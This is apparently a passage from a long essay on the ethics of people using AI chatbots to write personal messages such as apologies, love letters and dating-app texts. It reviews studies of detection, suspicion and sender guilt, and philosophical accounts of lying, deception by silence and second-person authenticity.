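Morgenstern and colleagues think that both groups were reacting to writing that did not suit its setting, such as effusive prose in an encyclopedia or promotional language from a friend. One student took "grammar stuff you do not need for texting someone" as a sign that a text message was written by AI. If this is right, recipients will become suspicious when a message sounds wrong for the relationship. They could then identify a careless sender who used AI, but they could also suspect someone who struggled all evening to write an unusually formal apology.

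A recipient may particularly trust her sense of whether the feeling is real. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), which examined how readers tried to tell machine translations from human ones, provides a little evidence against doing so. Readers cited voice and emotional tone in 5 of 13 wrong guesses but only 2 of 17 right ones, and some found the human translation "flat" and "mechanical". Popular signs such as the em dash did no better than chance. The numbers are tiny, and findings about novels may not apply to love letters.

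Some people are very good at detecting AI writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired annotators to label 300 nonfiction articles as human-written or AI-generated. The majority vote of five annotators who often wrote with AI was wrong about only one article. Russell and colleagues told their annotators to look for AI, while Zhu and Molnar's participants had no such instruction, which may explain the apparent conflict with Zhu and Molnar's finding about heavy users. Experience with AI may help people recognize it when they are looking for it, but not make them more likely to look. An article also offers far more text to examine than a four-sentence apology, and a recipient does not have four other experts to consult.

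These experiments leave out a partner's knowledge of how the sender usually writes. A sudden change of style is probably a better clue than any general sign of AI, but it cannot show whether the sender used a chatbot, asked a friend or took more care than usual.

### When recipients do suspect AI

Suspicion can also do harm, sometimes to the wrong person. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) studied Google's one-tap "smart replies" by having 219 pairs of strangers discuss a policy issue over text for about seven minutes. They randomly decided who could use smart replies, and nobody could see whether a partner's message was one. This let them estimate how the replies themselves affected the conversation.

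When one person used more smart replies, the other felt closer to them, rated them as more cooperative and sent warmer messages in return. Afterwards, participants guessed how often their partner had used smart replies. The more use they suspected, the less close and cooperative they judged the partner to be, even after the researchers controlled for actual use. Suspected use correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22), so some people benefited from smart replies without being suspected, while others were judged less favorably for replies they had written themselves.

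The evidence that smart replies improve how partners see each other is stronger than the evidence that suspecting someone of using them makes people like that person less. Hohenstein and colleagues randomly assigned access to smart replies but not suspicion, so participants who already found a partner cold may have then suspected that the partner was using smart replies.

Outside the laboratory, suspicion appears to be rare but growing. *Are you an AI?* (2026), an analysis of crisis counseling chats, found that clients suspected AI in 0.8% of conversations in June 2024 and in 2.6% in March 2025. They tended to become suspicious when a counselor failed to answer a question directly, repeated things, sounded impersonal or replied slowly, all of which a busy human might do. Counselors offered reassurance in 84% of these conversations, but only 55% of those clients felt less suspicious afterward.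 The clients were writing to strangers at a service, where a bot is easier to imagine than in a text from a spouse.

Dating apps also connect strangers, and some of their users have become very wary. Lennart Ante interviewed 45 dating app users for a 2026 paper on what Ante calls the Cyrano effect, after Rostand's play. According to Constructor University's *Love at first prompt?*, the term refers to the mixing of human and AI authorship in online romance and its effects on authenticity, trust and the impressions people make. Twenty-three of the users had used AI for their own profiles or messages. Most of them did not think they were cheating, and many felt that AI let them sound more like themselves. The other 22 had suspected or confirmed that a match was using AI.

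According to Blockchain Research Lab's *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, recipients described feeling "violated" and "duped". They had learned to look for excessive polish, generic compliments and overly fast replies, whereas the crisis clients had been suspicious of slow ones. Some tested a match by including slang or a typo to see if the other person would copy it. One said it was like having to be a forensic linguist. Recipients sometimes suspected people who simply wrote well.

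Ante's recipients were more suspicious than Zhu and Molnar's participants, but Ante had selected them because they had suspected or discovered AI use, so the interviews cannot show that dating app users in general are more wary. Blockchain Research Lab also cites a survey in which six in ten dating app users believed they had read an AI-written message. That suggests broad awareness, but someone who believes this about a past message may still not wonder about the one she is reading now.

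Dating offers a check that letters between established partners lack, because the two people eventually meet and the sender has to talk without help. Ante's senders dreaded this, and one compared preparing for a first date to cramming for an exam about a fake version of himself.

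## Whether silence about AI help deceives the recipient

Most of the dating app users who told Ante about their own AI use did not think they were cheating, while the people who received such messages felt tricked. Both groups may be partly right, because a sender can mislead someone without writing anything false. Suppose the man who forgot the dinner tells his girlfriend that he is sorry, and means it. He does not mention ChatGPT, and she assumes that he wrote the apology himself. Whether he has deceived her depends partly on the definition of deception, which philosophers dispute.

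### Lying, misleading, deceiving and withholding

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person, intending that person to believe it. By this definition, the man's "I am sorry" is not a lie, because he feels remorse. If he felt none, it would be a lie, but he could have told it without AI.

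The philosophers Thomas Carson and Jennifer Saul think that people can lie without intending to deceive anyone. Saul's example, described in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, is a frightened witness who denies seeing a murder although everyone knows that a camera recorded him there. Carson and Saul's definitions require the speaker to make a statement in a setting where people guarantee, at least implicitly, that what they say is true. Silence is therefore a lie only when it works as a statement. A California court found a prospective juror guilty of perjury because he stayed silent and did not raise his hand in response to questions, which amounted to answering no. Fallis, in *Lying and omissions*, similarly allows that silence can be a lie when people can take it as a communication.

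On the usual definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to acquire a false belief, or to keep one they would otherwise have lost. This can be done without making a statement, for example by wearing a wedding ring when unmarried. Deception has to succeed, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. Carson uses "mislead" more broadly, for causing a false belief intentionally or not.

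People can also deceive by saying something true, which philosophers call paltering. Suppose the girlfriend writes back that his words moved her, and the man answers, "I meant every one of them." His answer is true, but it strengthens her false belief that he wrote them.

Withholding information is the most disputed case. In 1977 Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted merely allowing someone to acquire or keep a false belief as deception, even when done unintentionally. By that standard, parents deceive a child when they don't correct the child's belief in Santa Claus, and senders deceive any recipient who wrongly assumes that no AI was involved. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes a narrower definition, under which withholding information is deception if it is deliberate and leads someone to a false conclusion. To deceive deliberately, a person must want the other to reach that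 conclusion.

Carson thinks that withholding information can be deception when there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to provide it. His example is a tax adviser who does not tell her client about an exemption that would save him a lot of money. James Mahon, in his review of Carson's book (*Lying and Deception*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), objects that the adviser might fail in her duty without intending her client to believe anything false.

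| Account | Requires a statement the speaker does not believe? | Requires an intention to mislead? | Requires a duty to speak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying, traditional definition | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lying, Carson and Saul | Yes | No | No |
| Misleading, in Carson's sense | No | No | No |
| Deceiving, usual definition | No | Yes | No |
| Deceiving by omission, Chisholm and Feehan | No | No | No |
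| Withholding as deception, Carson | No | Yes, though Mahon doubts that a breach of duty shows it | Yes, or a promise or clear expectation |

Mahon also separates deceiving people from keeping them ignorant. Someone who thinks the capital of Estonia is Riga has a false belief, which is different from simply not knowing the capital. A sender might argue that his recipient is only ignorant, since she never thought about who wrote the message. But the unsuspecting readers that Dolan described credited the sender with mental effort, so they behaved like people with a false belief, even if they had never put it into words.

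### What the recipient takes the message to mean

Someone who receives a personal message usually assumes that the sender chose the words, feels what they express and made some effort for the recipient. AI help can make any of these beliefs false while leaving the others true. The belief about wording matters largely because the wording is evidence for the other two. As Zhu and Molnar point out, a writer's choice of words, tone and sentence structure reveals something about the writer.

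Suppose a woman writes a condolence letter in Portuguese to a colleague's widow and has an AI assistant translate it into English. She chose what the letter says, feels it, and spent time on it, even though the AI chose the English words. The widow may overestimate the woman's English, but this hardly affects what the letter means to her. In the ABC News story, the artist Olivia Tai and the Bristol researcher Scott Claessens both accept that using AI may be justified for people who have dyslexia or whose partner speaks another language.

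A co-written breakup message is riskier. Suppose a man has decided to leave his partner, writes two sentences and asks the assistant to finish. The assistant adds, "I have realized that I need to learn to be on my own." If he is leaving for someone else, that is an ordinary lie. But he may also send it because it sounds right, without asking himself whether it is true. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, argues that every reasonable definition of lying requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false or at least does not believe to be true. If not believing the statement is enough, a man with no idea whether this was his reason has lied. If he must believe it to be false, he has instead produced what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, talk by someone indifferent to whether it is true. His partner may spend months thinking about a reason that the assistant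 made up, and he would help her more by deleting the sentence than by telling her about the AI.

The girlfriend of the man who forgot the dinner believes that he chose the words of his apology and took much trouble over them. She is wrong about both, although she is right that he is sorry. If the draft had included "I have been up all night trying to find the right words," he would have lied by sending it. Most AI drafts probably contain nothing about how they were written, so the recipient is left to draw her own conclusion.

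### The case that silence deceives

*People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it* (Sahebi and Montefiore, 2026) describes a colleague who praises someone's meeting notes, unaware that AI tidied them up, and a woman's old friend who delivers a eulogy that AI wrote. Sahebi and Montefiore regard the undisclosed use as deceptive in both cases, and ask separately whether it is wrong.

The case for calling silence deception is strongest when the sender knows about the recipient's false belief, benefits from it and would not want it corrected. Suppose the girlfriend replies that it means a lot to her that he sat down and wrote this. The man now knows what she believes, benefits because she forgives him partly for that reason, and hopes she never finds out.

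He did more than keep quiet, though he might reply that this was all he did and that nobody has to volunteer everything. He sent the text from his own phone, in the first person, in a conversation where she was used to reading his own words. This is more like wearing the wedding ring than failing to correct a stranger's mistake. It can satisfy even Mahon's demanding definition, under which the deceiver must produce the evidence that leads to the false belief. If so, he deceived her by acting, and the dispute over omissions and duties to speak does not settle his case.

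The sender could still deny that he intended to deceive the recipient. Perhaps he only wanted a clear apology and foresaw, but did not intend, that she would think he wrote it. Carson draws this distinction for a witness who lies to save his own life, where any deception of the court is an unintended side effect.

The man was relying on her false belief if adding "ChatGPT helped me put this into words" would have ruined the apology, but not if he would have been happy to add it. His wish to hide the AI is weaker evidence by itself, since people also hide things out of embarrassment. A man who is ashamed of his spelling may conceal the help even if his partner would not care.

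### The case that it does not

The man's best defense is that he really is sorry. His girlfriend wanted to know whether he regretted forgetting the dinner, and she correctly concluded that he did.

The girlfriend is right that the man is sorry, but she reached that belief on false evidence, since AI worded his apology. Carson discusses someone who sincerely believes a claim and knows there are serious reasons to doubt it, but presents it so that others will think the evidence is strong and unambiguous. Carson and Mahon agree that this person is trying to deceive others about the evidence, even though he believes the claim. The man's apology is similar if he wants his girlfriend to treat the wording as proof of his remorse. A qualified doctor who loses her diploma and hangs up a forged one also leaves her patients with a true belief about her training, but deceives them about the diploma.

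Another defense is that senders don't owe anyone an explanation of how they write. People don't list their discarded drafts or mention that they read the message to a sister first. Recipients don't expect them to, so under Carson's account nobody is improperly withholding anything. This defense is convincing for spelling corrections, translation, and most light editing, because the recipient's important beliefs remain true.

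The privacy argument is less convincing when the AI assistant wrote the whole message and the recipient cares about the effort. Privacy is also a better justification for silence than for misleading answers. Suppose a man sends his girlfriend an apology that an assistant wrote, and she asks whether he wrote it himself. He can say that he would rather not discuss it, though she will probably guess that he had help. Answering "yes" would be a lie, and answering "I meant every word" would be paltering, which means misleading someone with a true statement.

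### Whether conventions could change what silence means

The remaining defense is that people may stop assuming that a personal message is the sender's own writing. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home" when she is upstairs. The servant does not lie if he means only that it is an inconvenient time for her to see the visitor, and believes that the visitor understands this. Printed greeting cards depend on a similar understanding. If everyone came to read AI-written apologies as they read these cards, signing one would mean "I stand by this", and silence about the AI would mislead nobody.

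This defense works only if the girlfriend allows for AI when reading this apology and stops treating its wording as a sign of effort, and the man knows that she reads it this way. It isn't enough for her to know that people use chatbots. Carson's example of two hardened negotiators shows how much mutual knowledge such an excuse requires. Neither is lying when they misstate the highest price they will pay, because each knows that the other routinely does this and each knows that the other knows.

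Silence about AI help may not deceive recipients who expect such help, but ordinary recipients rarely seem to think of AI unprompted. Dating app users may be more likely to expect it, but a convention among some people isn't shared by everyone they write to. A student whose friends all send AI-written birthday messages can still deceive a grandmother who has never used a chatbot.

If people came to expect AI help with intimate messages, a thoughtful apology would be weaker evidence of remorse, and the sender would lose much of what he hoped to gain from it. A man who sends his girlfriend an apology written with AI cannot excuse his silence by saying that everyone now expects AI help if he is relying on her not to expect it.

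Couples can agree on their own convention about AI help much faster than society can. If a man tells his partner once that he uses ChatGPT to make his messages calmer after an argument, she can read his later apologies with that in mind, although she may still be misled if he goes from having it edit his messages to having it write them.

The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius held that there is no lie when the listener has expressly agreed to hear untruths. He extended this to presumed consent, as when someone comforts a sick friend with a falsehood. An express agreement between partners is a good reason for not mentioning AI help with later messages. Presumed consent is much easier to abuse, because the sender decides what the recipient would have agreed to and has an interest in the answer.

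### Whether the deception is wrong

Some people feel better about misleading someone than about lying to them. Webber (2023) sets out three philosophical views. Saul sees no general moral difference between the two, Clea Rees thinks misleading is usually worse, and Webber thinks lying is. Rees argues that listeners have to trust both what a speaker asserts and what the speaker implies, and that a liar exploits only the first kind of trust while a misleader exploits both.

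The opposing argument is that a liar is fully responsible for the listener's false belief, while someone who misleads is only partly responsible, because the listener draws the false conclusion herself. Saul responds by comparing two mugging victims, one careful and one who walks through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet in view. The careless victim helped cause the mugging, but the mugger is no less to blame. The reviewer of Saul's book is not persuaded, because a misled listener has to form the false belief, whereas a mugging victim doesn't have to do anything.

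For AI messages, Saul seems closer to the truth. The girlfriend read her boyfriend's apology as people normally read one, and he knew she would, so her inference was not careless. Barber (2019) argues in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* that the long dispute over lying and misleading has caused ethicists to overlook a broader moral category, dishonest speech.

Carson defends a strong moral presumption against harmful deception, because people cannot pursue their interests effectively when they act on false beliefs. By this standard, a ghostwritten birthday greeting usually does little wrong, but an AI-written apology after an affair may do a great deal, since the recipient may decide to stay in the relationship partly because of it. Mahon thinks Carson pays too little attention to wrongs that don't depend on harm, such as abusing someone's trust. On that view, even a birthday greeting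 to a grandmother is slightly wrong if the sender exploits her trust, although the greeting is nice and she never learns who wrote it.

Disclosure would remove the deception in all of these cases, though it may leave other objections to delegating the words.

### Guilt among senders

Senders often feel that they are being dishonest. *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine’s Day could be disastrous* (Givi, Kirk and Hass, 2026) describes experiments in which hundreds of participants imagined sending emotional messages to loved ones, such as appreciation emails, birthday cards and love letters. They felt guiltier when they imagined using AI than when they imagined writing the message themselves. Givi and colleagues attribute this to a "source-credit discrepancy", a gap between who wrote a message and who appears to have written it.

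In the five experiments, people felt as guilty about having a friend secretly write the message as about using AI, but they felt no guilt over greeting cards with printed messages. The guilt was weaker if they never delivered the message or if the recipient was only an acquaintance.

The greeting card result suggests that using someone else's words is not enough to cause guilt, and the result for messages written by a friend suggests that the ghostwriter does not have to be a machine. The obvious explanation for both is that people feel guilty about hiding the help. This also fits the result for undelivered messages, which deceive nobody. It fits the result for acquaintances less well, because an acquaintance is just as wrong about who wrote the message as a close friend would be. People apparently feel guilty both about creating a false belief and about falling short of what someone close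 to them expects.

The Prindle Institute (2023) argues instead that a human ghostwriter is no better because the words come from someone outside the relationship, as when a teenager's mother writes the teenager's apology. But whoever writes the verse in a greeting card is also an outsider, and the cards caused no guilt. Cards differ from AI messages in other ways too, since people expect little from printed verse and many senders add a few lines of their own. Comparing a secretly AI-written note with an openly AI-written one would better test whether secrecy causes the guilt.

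Danielle Hass, one of the three researchers, told ABC News that guilt exists here "to show us our interpersonal wrongdoings". The experiments can't establish that. Guilt shows that people have absorbed a norm, here that a heartfelt message should be the sender's own work, but not that the norm is justified. People who have left a strict religion may feel guilty about eating a forbidden food long after they stop believing it is wrong, and others feel no guilt about real wrongs that everyone around them accepts. The participants were also imagining the situation, so some may have reported the guilt they thought a decent person would feel.

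Senders' guilt is better evidence about what they know. *Greed, Guilt, and Generative AI* (2026), a dissertation by Hass, attributes the guilt to people perceiving this use of AI as dishonest. If so, senders expect the recipient to believe that they wrote the message, so it is harder for them to say later that they thought everyone assumed AI was used. Hass also told ABC News that people who had used AI before felt just as guilty as people who had not. If a new convention already made the practice acceptable, previous users should feel less guilty than the others.

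These results may not apply equally to every kind of message. Hass's examples of heartfelt messages in TechRadar's *I write about AI for a living* were birthday wishes, love letters, wedding vows and notes of appreciation. Someone writing an apology already feels guilty about the offense, and someone writing a breakup message may believe that AI will help them be kinder, so either could feel differently about using it.

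### The gap between readers and writers

Readers and writers judge the need to disclose AI use differently. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (Fang, Wen and Lee, 2026) reports a study of 727 US adults, who each read one scenario about an AI-assisted text. They were randomly assigned the role of its reader or its writer and asked whether it was necessary to disclose the AI use.

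The odds that writers would say disclosure was necessary were 79.7% lower than the odds for readers. If 70% of readers said so, for example, about 32% of writers would. Because roles were assigned at random, the role itself probably caused the difference. Fang and colleagues suggest that writers may give themselves too much credit for the result and so see less to disclose. They also cite earlier research by Draxler and colleagues in which people were less likely to acknowledge help from AI than help from a person.

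The size of the gap depended on how the writer had used AI. The 79.7% figure is for a writer who could not have produced the text alone, put in little effort, gave the AI little direction and used its output only indirectly. In the same statistical model, the gap nearly disappears if this writer instead steers the AI toward a specific goal. Readers then see less need for disclosure, while writers see slightly more. Fang and colleagues had not expected the two groups to move in opposite directions.

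Readers were also more likely to want disclosure when the writer had used the AI's text with few changes, which multiplied the odds by about 2.6. How much effort the writer put in made no detectable difference, which fits poorly with the theory that people mainly want to know how much trouble the sender took. But the scenarios involved texts such as cover letters, tutorials and stories, and a partner reading an apology has much more reason to care about the writer's effort than someone reading a tutorial. The gap between senders and recipients of personal messages could therefore be larger or smaller than the one found here.

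### The double standard for one's own use

Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *People have different expectations for their own versus others' use*, found a different double standard. In August 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, they showed 765 US adults examples of AI changing a text, voice or video message. Participants rated other people's likelihood of using such tools at 71 out of 100 and their own at 40.

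However, participants rated their own use as slightly less acceptable than other people's, at 53 compared with 58. Their views about what was acceptable also predicted how much they expected to use AI themselves much more closely than how much they expected others to use it. They seemed to think they would follow their principles and others would not. Purcell and colleagues note that some of this could be participants trying to look good.

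Whether people objected to secrecy depended on how the researchers asked. In an earlier study of 477 UK adults, each participant rated the acceptability of both open and secret use, which scored 3.41 and 2.72 out of 5. In the 2022 study, each participant saw only one version, and the scores were 57 and 54 out of 100, a difference that could be due to chance. The secret version simply lacked a notice about AI, and people may not have thought about its absence.

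This makes it hard to say how much people object to secret AI use. A recipient who has never considered the issue may seem not to mind, but then object strongly when she learns that her partner hid the AI's help from her. Purcell and colleagues also asked about people in general, and a participant might tolerate secrecy from a stranger but not from a spouse.

### Would you be comfortable telling them?

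Sarah Newman, who directs art and education at Harvard's metaLAB and worked with Tai on the confession box, proposed a test in the ABC News story. She said people thinking of using AI to write their wedding vows shouldn't do it if they would be uncomfortable telling their partner.

Asking how the sender would feel if the recipient found out is a quick test that works well for the central case. A man who would be horrified if his girlfriend learned he had used ChatGPT is probably relying on her not knowing. The test also makes him think about her reaction when only he and the chatbot are in the conversation.

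But people can feel uncomfortable for reasons unrelated to deception. Someone with dyslexia may dread admitting to any help with writing. Another sender may expect unfair criticism, since Claessens says that people view AI users negatively even when they are honest about it. Under the test, both would have to give up help that may not mislead anyone about anything important.

Misleading messages can also pass the test of whether the sender would be comfortable telling the recipient about the AI's help. A sender who sees nothing wrong with AI may feel entirely comfortable and never find out that his partner disagrees. If the gap that Fang and colleagues found also exists in private life, many senders will make this mistake in good faith. A sender may also be willing to tell his partner without having done so, and until he does, his partner has the same false belief.

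Imagining the roles reversed helps a little. Under Carson's version of the Golden Rule, people who claim they may do something to another person cannot consistently object when someone does the same to them in similar circumstances. A man who would be hurt to learn that ChatGPT wrote his girlfriend's love letters should not secretly send her AI-written ones. But if he cares little about letters and she keeps every one, he could pass this test and still mislead her about something she values.

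The sender would do better to ask whether the recipient would understand the message differently if she knew how he wrote it, and whether that would change what she does next. The answer is probably yes for the apology after an affair and no for the translated condolence. If he doesn't know, he can ask her what she thinks about AI-written messages in general, preferably before he needs to apologize to her.

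## Whether delegating the words wrongs the recipient even when disclosed

Suppose the man who forgot the dinner adds "ChatGPT helped me write this" to his apology. His girlfriend is no longer misled about who chose the words, but she may still feel that he owed her something more personal. The philosopher Battisti (2025) argues in *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI* that she can be right, because some duties in a relationship are fulfilled only if the person who owes them performs them personally.

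Battisti imagines a couple, Jamie and Kia, arguing by text message. Jamie pastes Kia's messages into ChatGPT, reviews the replies and sends them to her. They are better than anything Jamie could have written, but they match what he means. Kia is persuaded and they make peace. Many people will feel that Jamie did something wrong, but it is hard to say what, because the result is good for both of them.

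### Secrecy, effort and commitment

Battisti considers three explanations and finds none sufficient. The most obvious is that Jamie hid his use of ChatGPT. Hiding something can be the main wrong, as when someone conceals their real job from a new partner, but Kia might still have been unhappy if Jamie had told her about ChatGPT. Battisti compares him to a student who hides a cheat sheet during an exam. The student hides it because using it is already wrong, and showing it to the teacher would not make the exam fair.

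Battisti argues that laziness on Jamie's part would not be enough to wrong Jamie's partner, because some people settle arguments with very little effort and nobody thinks they wrong their partners. Jamie might also work as hard with ChatGPT as someone else would without it.

Using ChatGPT to write an intimate message sometimes shows that the sender does not care enough about the relationship. But a sender who knows that they express themselves badly may use it because they care, and is arguably more committed than someone who walks away from every disagreement.

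Battisti removes the explanations one at a time, which weakens the argument. If Jamie confesses and Kia is still unhappy, she may think he was lazy or did not care. To show that something else is wrong, Battisti needs a case in which Jamie is open about using ChatGPT, works hard and plainly cares, and Kia still has a complaint.

Research at the University of Kent suggests that effort and care explain much of what people dislike about using AI for personal messages. Collins reports in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* that the researchers ran six studies with nearly 4,000 UK participants. Participants judged people who used AI for these messages to be lazier, less caring, less trustworthy and less authentic, even when they were honest about it and the writing was good. Jim Everett, one of the researchers, said that users risk being judged both for making less effort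 and for seeming to care less about what the task represents. The lower authenticity ratings give Battisti some support, but participants may have thought the users inauthentic because they seemed not to care.

### Second-person authenticity

People usually understand authenticity as being true to oneself. Battisti thinks that this idea is little use here, because nobody else can see a person's true self, so Kia could hardly complain that Jamie had failed to live up to his. Second-person authenticity is instead something that a partner can judge. It has two conditions, which can be called authorship and consistency:

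- **Authorship:** the person performs the action themselves, which includes going through the thinking and feeling that it requires.
- **Consistency:** the action fits the character that the person has shown in the relationship, which Battisti calls their practical identity.

A normally sober person who gets drunk and makes inappropriate jokes to a partner is the author of those jokes, but the jokes do not fit the person the partner knows. Consistency still allows people to change. In another of Battisti's examples, Anthony, a shy man, takes acting classes and becomes more outgoing. His partner can still recognize him, because the change is gradual or because she understands why he wanted it. His consistency is judged by how he has actually behaved with her, not by a romanticized picture of him.

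Many tasks in a relationship do not need this kind of authenticity. Battisti imagines someone who has agreed to mow the lawn but does it badly, and so pays a gardener. The partner gets a better lawn and has no reason to object. Battisti calls this an outcome-based obligation, because only the result matters. Later the partner's sister dies, and the same person, who is also bad at comforting people, pays a psychologist to comfort her. The psychologist may be more skilled, but the partner wanted comfort from the person she lives with. This is an authenticity-based obligation, which can be fulfilled only by acting personally. Battisti thinks that settling a dispute and asking for forgiveness are usually authenticity-based obligations too.

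In the original story, Jamie fails the consistency condition. He could not have produced the content of the messages without ChatGPT and may not even fully understand them, so Kia cannot see them as coming from the man she knows. Battisti then changes the story so that Jamie uploads all his past conversations with Kia and ChatGPT imitates him. The messages now fit his character, but he still fails the authorship condition, because copying and reviewing the text is not enough to meet it. He would have to work out the structure, the information and the ideas himself. The ideas do not have to be original, but they should come from his own thoughts and feelings about Kia.

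The consistency condition does little to explain what is wrong with the original ChatGPT messages. The serious objection to them is that Jamie did not do the thinking. Suppose he instead reads a book about apologizing and spends a weekend writing by far the best apology of his life. He could not have written it a week earlier, but it would be odd for Kia to call it inauthentic, and Battisti's treatment of Anthony suggests that she should not. An apology can therefore be much better than Jamie's usual ones and still be his.

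### Does performing an apology require composing it?

Battisti holds that sincere remorse is not enough and that Jamie must also "bear the cost of executing the apology". This could mean that he has to deliver the apology himself or that he has to compose it, but the argument works only if he has to compose it.

People perform many serious acts in words they did not write. Couples who recite traditional wedding vows, for example, are as married as those who write their own. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) describes an apology as a way of respecting someone by acknowledging and renouncing a wrong, which requires the ability to change one's behavior intentionally. It argues that chatbots cannot apologize for themselves because they lack the necessary moral agency. But Jamie has that agency, so he can renounce what he did and behave differently no matter who wrote the sentences.

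*Chatbot apologies* also points out that a rote apology is inadequate after serious harm and may even be insulting. An AI-written apology that would suit any quarrel is rote, and so is a handwritten one that says only "Sorry if I upset you."

The psychologist example does not settle the matter either, because the psychologist does all the consoling. Battisti accepts that Jamie's case is not analogous, since Jamie does at least apologize. A closer comparison would be someone who asks a psychologist what to say, goes home, says it and stays with his grieving partner all evening. Few people would think he had failed to console her.

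The best argument that composing matters comes from *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing* (Weirich, 2023), a Prindle Institute essay that also objects to human ghostwriters. Weirich uses "emotional outsourcing" to mean avoiding an emotional task by giving it to someone or something else. Words can perform acts, as when a promise binds the person who makes it, and Weirich argues that emotional writing does this partly through the process of composing it. On this view, writing a thank-you note is an act of appreciation, and working out how to express care for people is an act of care. If ChatGPT writes the note, the recipient is still thanked, but some of the appreciation never takes place.

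Weirich's main example is a letter that Vanderbilt University sent to its students after a shooting at Michigan State University. Many people were upset to learn that ChatGPT had written it, and the administration apologized. Weirich finds nothing insincere in the content or objectionable in the wording. A human administrator would also have started from similar letters. Weirich thinks people were upset because the writing came from outside the relationship between the university and its students.

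Weirich also imagines someone who writes a love letter, goes through a breakup and sends the same letter to a new partner. Although the sender wrote every word, Weirich would still be annoyed to receive it, because the earlier emotional work was not done with the new partner in mind. Admitting that the letter was written for an ex would probably make things worse. The new partner's complaint is therefore about more than deception, because the sender wrote the letter without thinking about her. Battisti can explain this too, because the thinking and feeling behind an apology are supposed to arise from the relationship with that particular partner.

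If what matters is that the sender thinks about the recipient, composing the text is a common way to do that but not the only way. Battisti's clearest example of acceptable AI help is translation, after which the recipient may read no words that the sender chose. So the duty to apologize personally cannot be a duty to choose the words. It is more plausibly a duty to work out what one did, why it hurt and what to say about it. Jamie neglects this duty if he pastes Kia's text into ChatGPT and forwards the answer. He largely fulfills it if he writes rough notes on all three points and asks ChatGPT to put them clearly.

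The wording still has some value of its own. Wang and Luppi argue that saying the words is part of the act of apologizing or declaring love, so delegating them can seem to the partner to change the act itself. They think intimate language gets much of its force from its risks and imperfections, which show a particular person struggling to say what they mean. Kia may reasonably miss that struggle in a polished message based on Jamie's notes. But people can disappoint each other without failing in a duty. For example, a partner who buys a dull birthday present has usually not wronged anyone.

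### Why a friend's advice seems different

People often ask friends how to answer a partner, and most see nothing wrong with it. If that is acceptable, asking ChatGPT should be too. It might even be better, since the partner may not want those friends to know about the couple's arguments.

Battisti distinguishes two kinds of help a friend could give Jamie. The friend can ask Socratic questions that help Jamie understand the argument and his own feelings before he talks to Kia. Jamie still does the thinking, and Battisti has no objection to using ChatGPT in the same way. The friend can also read Kia's messages and tell Jamie what to write. Battisti thinks this raises the same problem as ChatGPT's messages, because the reply comes from the thoughts and feelings of someone outside the relationship.

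This is consistent, though it means rejecting a common habit that most people regard as harmless. The line between asking a question and supplying the content is also less clear than it looks. "Do you think she felt that your work mattered more than she did?" is a question, but it gives Jamie the most important idea in his apology. How he uses that idea probably matters more than whether it came as a question. The insight becomes his if he thinks about it and realizes that it is true, but not if he copies it into the message because it sounds perceptive.

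Battisti sees the main difference between friends and AI as how often people can use them, because ChatGPT is always available and unlikely to refuse. Battisti cites a January 2024 survey in which 33% of US men and 14% of US women aged 18 to 34 had used ChatGPT for relationship advice. This availability makes it much easier for someone to stop writing their own messages, like the husband in the Reddit thread who used ChatGPT for every card and apology, but it does not make a single AI-written apology worse than one dictated by a friend.

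The privacy advantage is doubtful too. Wang and Luppi point out that a partner whose messages are put into a chatbot has not chosen to share them with it, and they cite an interviewee in another study who did not want to paste messages in because "it's also their texts". Kia could object to this even if Jamie wrote every word of his answer.

### Lavazza's co-authored apology

Lavazza (2025), in *AI, Authenticity, and the Chatbot between Us*, shares many of Battisti's ethical concerns but argues that AI can sometimes improve how partners treat each other. In his version, Jamie keeps refining his prompt and changing ChatGPT's answers until the message seems right, which makes the two something like co-authors.

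Lavazza gives three arguments for this. First, Jamie may realize how limited his emotional vocabulary is and find words he would not have found alone. The second argument comes from Immanuel Kant, who thought that an act has moral worth when a person does it out of duty, not merely because they feel like it. If Jamie finds apologizing hard but uses ChatGPT because he knows he owes Kia an apology, his effort is commendable. The third draws on the extended mind, the theory that a tool can become part of a person's thinking. For example, a man who cannot form new memories might rely on a notebook as other people rely on their memory. If ChatGPT could be part of Jamie's mind in this way, the apology would be his own.

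Battisti's reply, *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity* (2025), sets aside the extended mind thesis because it would matter mainly in a future where people could reach a language model directly, for example through a brain–computer interface. Another reason to doubt that the thesis applies to Jamie is that a notebook returns what its owner wrote in it, whereas ChatGPT can give Jamie a reason for being sorry that he had never thought of.

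Battisti answers the Kantian argument in two ways. First, authenticity does not mean following one's inclinations. An arrogant man who never apologizes must still make the apology himself when he has done something very wrong, however much he dislikes it. Second, people are obliged to do only what they can. Jamie may be able to write a modest apology alone and a better one with ChatGPT, but he owes Kia only the modest one.

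This second point shows that Jamie does not have to use ChatGPT, which is compatible with Lavazza's claim that using it can be praiseworthy. It does not show that he should avoid it. Battisti rejects the reply that Jamie *can* give the better apology because ChatGPT is available, on the ground that he must apologize without such help, but that ground is itself in dispute.

Battisti's objection to co-authorship itself is stronger. Kia cannot tell which parts of the message came from Jamie, or whether the relationship could last without outside help. At best she can postpone judgment until she sees whether he learns to apologize better. Lavazza seems to agree that Kia might not regard the obligation as fulfilled if Jamie learns nothing about handling disagreements. Battisti would still let Jamie use ChatGPT for proofreading, to correct typos or point out passages that Kia might misunderstand.

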